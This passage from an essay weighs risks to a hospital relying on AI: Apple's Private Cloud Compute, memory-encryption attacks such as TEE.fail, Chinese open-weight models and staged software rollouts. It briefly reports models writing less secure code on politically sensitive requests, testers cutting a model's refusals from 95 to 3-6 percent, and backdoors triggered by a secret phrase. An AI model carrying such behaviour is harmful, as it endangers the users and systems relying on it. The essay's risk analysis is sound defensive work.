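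In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Nvidia's AI chips, Intel processors with confidential computing and Google's Titan security chip. In addition to using encrypted memory, Apple treats the software outside the protected area as a potential threat to the user and applies the same rules on publication and administrators' access to it. Apple also keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data, it requires evidence based on chips from at least two independent makers.

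In the Apple forum post *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked whether the original guarantees hold unchanged on other companies' hardware and what evidence users get about where Apple processed a request. According to Apple's announcement, which partly addresses these questions, the requirements are the same, but the full set of protections was to arrive gradually during a summer preview.

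Relying on more than one chipmaker became more important in 2025, when academic researchers published three physical attacks on the memory encryption in Intel and AMD processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires someone to attach equipment costing about $50 to $1,000 to the server's memory. TEE.fail recovered keys that sign attestations, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers showed that this also undermines the attestation evidence for Nvidia's AI chips.

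Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access to the hardware, and AMD planned no fix. Nvidia said that physical security measures reduce the risk to its chips. These answers are fair for a customer worried about internet hackers or a remote administrator, but much less satisfactory for one who distrusts the data centre's owner, because the owner can open any server. Apple's use of a second chip maker and a ledger of machines should help here, since a forger would need to defeat both chips and use a listed machine.

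Confidential computing therefore protects the hospital well against remote intruders and most of the operator's staff, but less well against a determined owner or a government agency that can send someone into the building.

### Running an open-weight model locally

A hospital can remove the operator by running an open-weight model on its own machines. No outside company then keeps logs of its requests, changes the model overnight or turns it off. But the hospital has to buy the machines and maintain the software that runs the model. That software has flaws too, and Ben-Sasson and Riancho's list of vulnerable products includes Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

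Flaws in the model itself remain wherever it runs, because the weights are the same. This distinction between a model and where it runs is central to a recent dispute over American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and published their report on 20 November. The two Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through America because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

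Airbnb uses versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. It runs them on servers in the United States, and committees of US lawmakers accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data straight to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees warn that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. Such steps would cut companies off from improvements without stopping the copies they already run. The service provider that owns the servers can still interrupt Airbnb's service.

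The committees' worry about the models' behaviour is harder to dismiss. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Running the models on local machines does not prevent this. The finding does not establish that anyone planted the behaviour, which could be a side effect of training a model to avoid those topics, but the code is a security risk in either case.

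Customers may also not know which model a product uses. Anysphere sells Composer 2 under its own name but built it on a model from Moonshot, which became public only when an independent developer noticed. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. This would help the hospital with the inventory for its exit plan, whatever country the models come from.

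The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the cost of removal. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A company that keeps good tests and its own training examples can change models far more cheaply than a phone company can replace the radios on its towers. The committees reply that adapted and renamed copies of models are harder to find than radios, and the Composer 2 case supports this point.

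Open weights also create risks for everyone else. An operator that can cut off a customer's access can use the same power to stop a criminal, but nobody can cut off access to a model that has already been downloaded. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' figures for the newest open model from Zhipu, another Chinese company. The model normally refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but testers reduced that to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400.

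The report's 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026)). In October, the Department of Homeland Security had already ordered DeepSeek's technology removed from federal civilian agencies' systems (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). Smalley quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who supports the report and expects companies to ignore security whenever a cheaper product is available.

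Most of the published criticism dates from the summer, when the administration was considering a wider ban. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 companies, called such a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Microsoft signed a letter defending open models. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells chips to people who run these models.

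Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, also opposes a ban, although Anthropic competes with these models and might gain from one. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether American businesses use that government's open models. But he wants mandatory safety tests for all models, open and closed, before release. Chinese industry experts told a state-run newspaper that the US lawmakers' inquiry to DoorDash was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026)).

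Some of this criticism overlooks that the report proposes something narrower than a general ban. But a hospital might well count as critical infrastructure, and a rule against its model would have the same effect as an order to shut it off. The hospital could avoid that by choosing an American open-weight model, though with some loss of quality. According to the committees' figures, the best American open-weight model ranks tenth in an independent ranking, behind six from China.

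### Between a release and its users

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices. The update was a small file that described new kinds of attack to CrowdStrike's software. In an analysis published that August, CrowdStrike reported that the file required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it crashed and caused Windows to crash too. Earlier tests had not exposed the mismatch, and a bug in an automatic check let the file through.

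CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many machines kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

A staged rollout would have prevented most of this. The supplier sends a release to a small group first, watches for trouble, and then extends it. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 percent of the machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike had used stages for its main software but sent these small files to everyone at once, because they were meant to stop attacks already under way. Cloudflare sent out its oversized file all at once in 2025 for the same reason. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced stages for the small files and let customers choose when to receive them.

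Releasing updates in stages works best for catching faults that are obvious at once. Suppose a new version of the hospital assistant's model omits an allergy from one additional note in 1,000. If the operator first tries it on 1 percent of a million daily notes, there will be about ten extra omissions a day, scattered among ordinary mistakes at many hospitals. Nobody will notice them unless the operator compares the two versions directly. A backdoor that waits for a secret phrase would probably cause no visible fault at any stage. The first group should include every type of customer, but not all the hospitals in one city.

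Version locking, or pinning, lets the customer decide when to update. It blocks faulty and malicious releases but preserves every old flaw. The customer needs to know what the lock covers. Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind, but their computers crashed too because that setting applied to the program and not to the small files. A hospital that locks the version of a hosted model may have the same problem if the operator can still edit the model's standing instructions or filters.

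A waiting period is a compromise between locking and immediate updates. PyPI suggests setting installation tools to ignore any package less than three days old. This prevents exposure if somebody finds and removes the malicious version before the wait ends. The malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx packages were all removed in under four hours, so a customer with a three-day wait would not have installed them. The same wait would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, which went unnoticed for months.

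Delaying an urgent fix is a mistake. Anyone who waited three days to install the October PHP patch was still exposed when the mass attacks began. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and one organisation in 50 suffers a break-in if it leaves a publicly known flaw open for three days. If both kinds of break-in do equal harm, waiting three days is 200 times as dangerous as installing the fix at once. Waiting does almost no harm when a release only adds features.

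PyPI therefore recommends pairing the wait with software that checks for known vulnerabilities. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, let security fixes skip the wait by default, and users can exempt a single version by hand. The decision to treat a fix as urgent should rest on an independent warning, because the maker of a malicious release could easily call it an emergency patch.

Another weakness of waiting is that someone has to install an update first. If everyone had waited three days in March, they would all have installed the LiteLLM package together, and the crashes that exposed the attack would have happened three days later than they did.

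The March figures give a rough idea of how many early users the system needs. At about 780 downloads a minute, some 61,600 people or machines had fetched the package before the first report reached PyPI after 79 minutes. If discovery always took that many downloads, and only 1 percent of those users installed new versions immediately, the first report would come after

61,600 / 7.8 ≈ 7,900 minutes

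or five and a half days, well after the waiting period had ended. About 2 percent would have to go first for PyPI to remove the package within three days. This is a single case, and a quieter piece of malicious code might need far more downloads.

PyPI works with security researchers who scan new packages, so discovering a malicious release does not depend only on unlucky users. The researchers can examine a release while everyone else waits, and reports from the most trusted ones can block a package automatically, as happened with Telnyx. An attacker could respond by writing code that stays inactive for a week. This would defeat a test that only observes the package's behavior, but not necessarily an inspection of its code.

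Hospitals could organise the first step themselves. A hospital with a good technical department could test each new version of the assistant with invented patient records, on a machine with no access to real ones, while the others wait for its report. The others would have to share the cost, or the hospital that goes first would eventually decide to wait too.
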